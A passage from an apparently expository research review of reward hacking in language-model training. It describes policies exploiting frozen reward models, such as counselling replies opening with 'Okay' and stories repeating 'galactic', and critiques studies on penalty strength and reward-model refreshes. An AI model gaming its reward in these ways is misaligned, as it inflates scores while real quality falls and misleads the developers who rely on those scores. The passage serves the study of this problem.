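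Some of the exploits were harmless in any single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't penalize a phrase for recurring across answers. Comparing two recent answers wouldn't help much either if both contain the same phrase. The penalty writer can detect the repetition because it reads many answers together.

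Baldo and colleagues also tested whether better data could repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and the other did. The preferred answers also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. They then froze the retrained model and trained a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits differed from the earlier ones.

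One refresh was therefore not enough, even when it targeted known exploits. But the new labels came from models, and requiring high scores from the old reward model kept some of that model's biases in the data. Comparisons of the new policy's replies by psychologists might have improved the reward model more. The experiment also stopped after one refresh, while Wolf and colleagues saw gains for about three rounds.

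### Can staying close make exploitation worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stronger penalty in initial training can increase exploitation later. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed comparisons at three penalty strengths (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. They then trained each policy against a frozen ensemble of three reward models and tracked the policy's accuracy on school maths problems. To measure the damage, they expressed reward and accuracy relative to their starting values and added up the amount by which reward exceeded accuracy. This total rose with the penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

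Their explanation is that a strong penalty makes answers too uniform, which pushes them into areas where the reward models disagree. Disagreement did rise with the penalty, but the three policies had almost the same entropy before the second phase, and the most penalised one gained entropy during it. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data.

The damage measure is also hard to trust. The gap between reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition is the reverse of exploitation. With the weakest penalty, the gap fell to about minus 3 million. Dividing an accuracy of 0.36 by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero gives 3 million, so the first accuracy reading in that run was probably zero. If so, that run's damage score isn't comparable with the other two. With three conditions, the predicted order would also appear by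 chance one time in six. At most, the result justifies testing whether a stronger penalty makes a frozen reward model safer.

### How far the game results apply

A language model usually gets one score for a whole answer, so it can't earn more reward by repeating an exploit within that answer, as the Atari agents did with their near misses. The single score also rules out mistimed rewards. The model can still use the same trick on every prompt, as the "Okay" replies show. Baldo and colleagues tested longer episodes, letting a policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarding the average score, and quality still rose and then fell.

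The stronger starting point probably explains why early labels worked better here than in the 2017 ablation. With a frozen reward model, the language models usually improved before they got worse, so a developer could stop at the best point. In the counselling task, stopping there would have given a benchmark score of 3.69 instead of 3.39, without any new labels.

Finding that point requires a measure of quality that the policy isn't optimising. In Atari, the game's score is an exact measure. Most language tasks have no such score, so the options are to collect more human judgments, which freezing the reward model was supposed to reduce the need for, or to use another model, which may share the reward model's errors.
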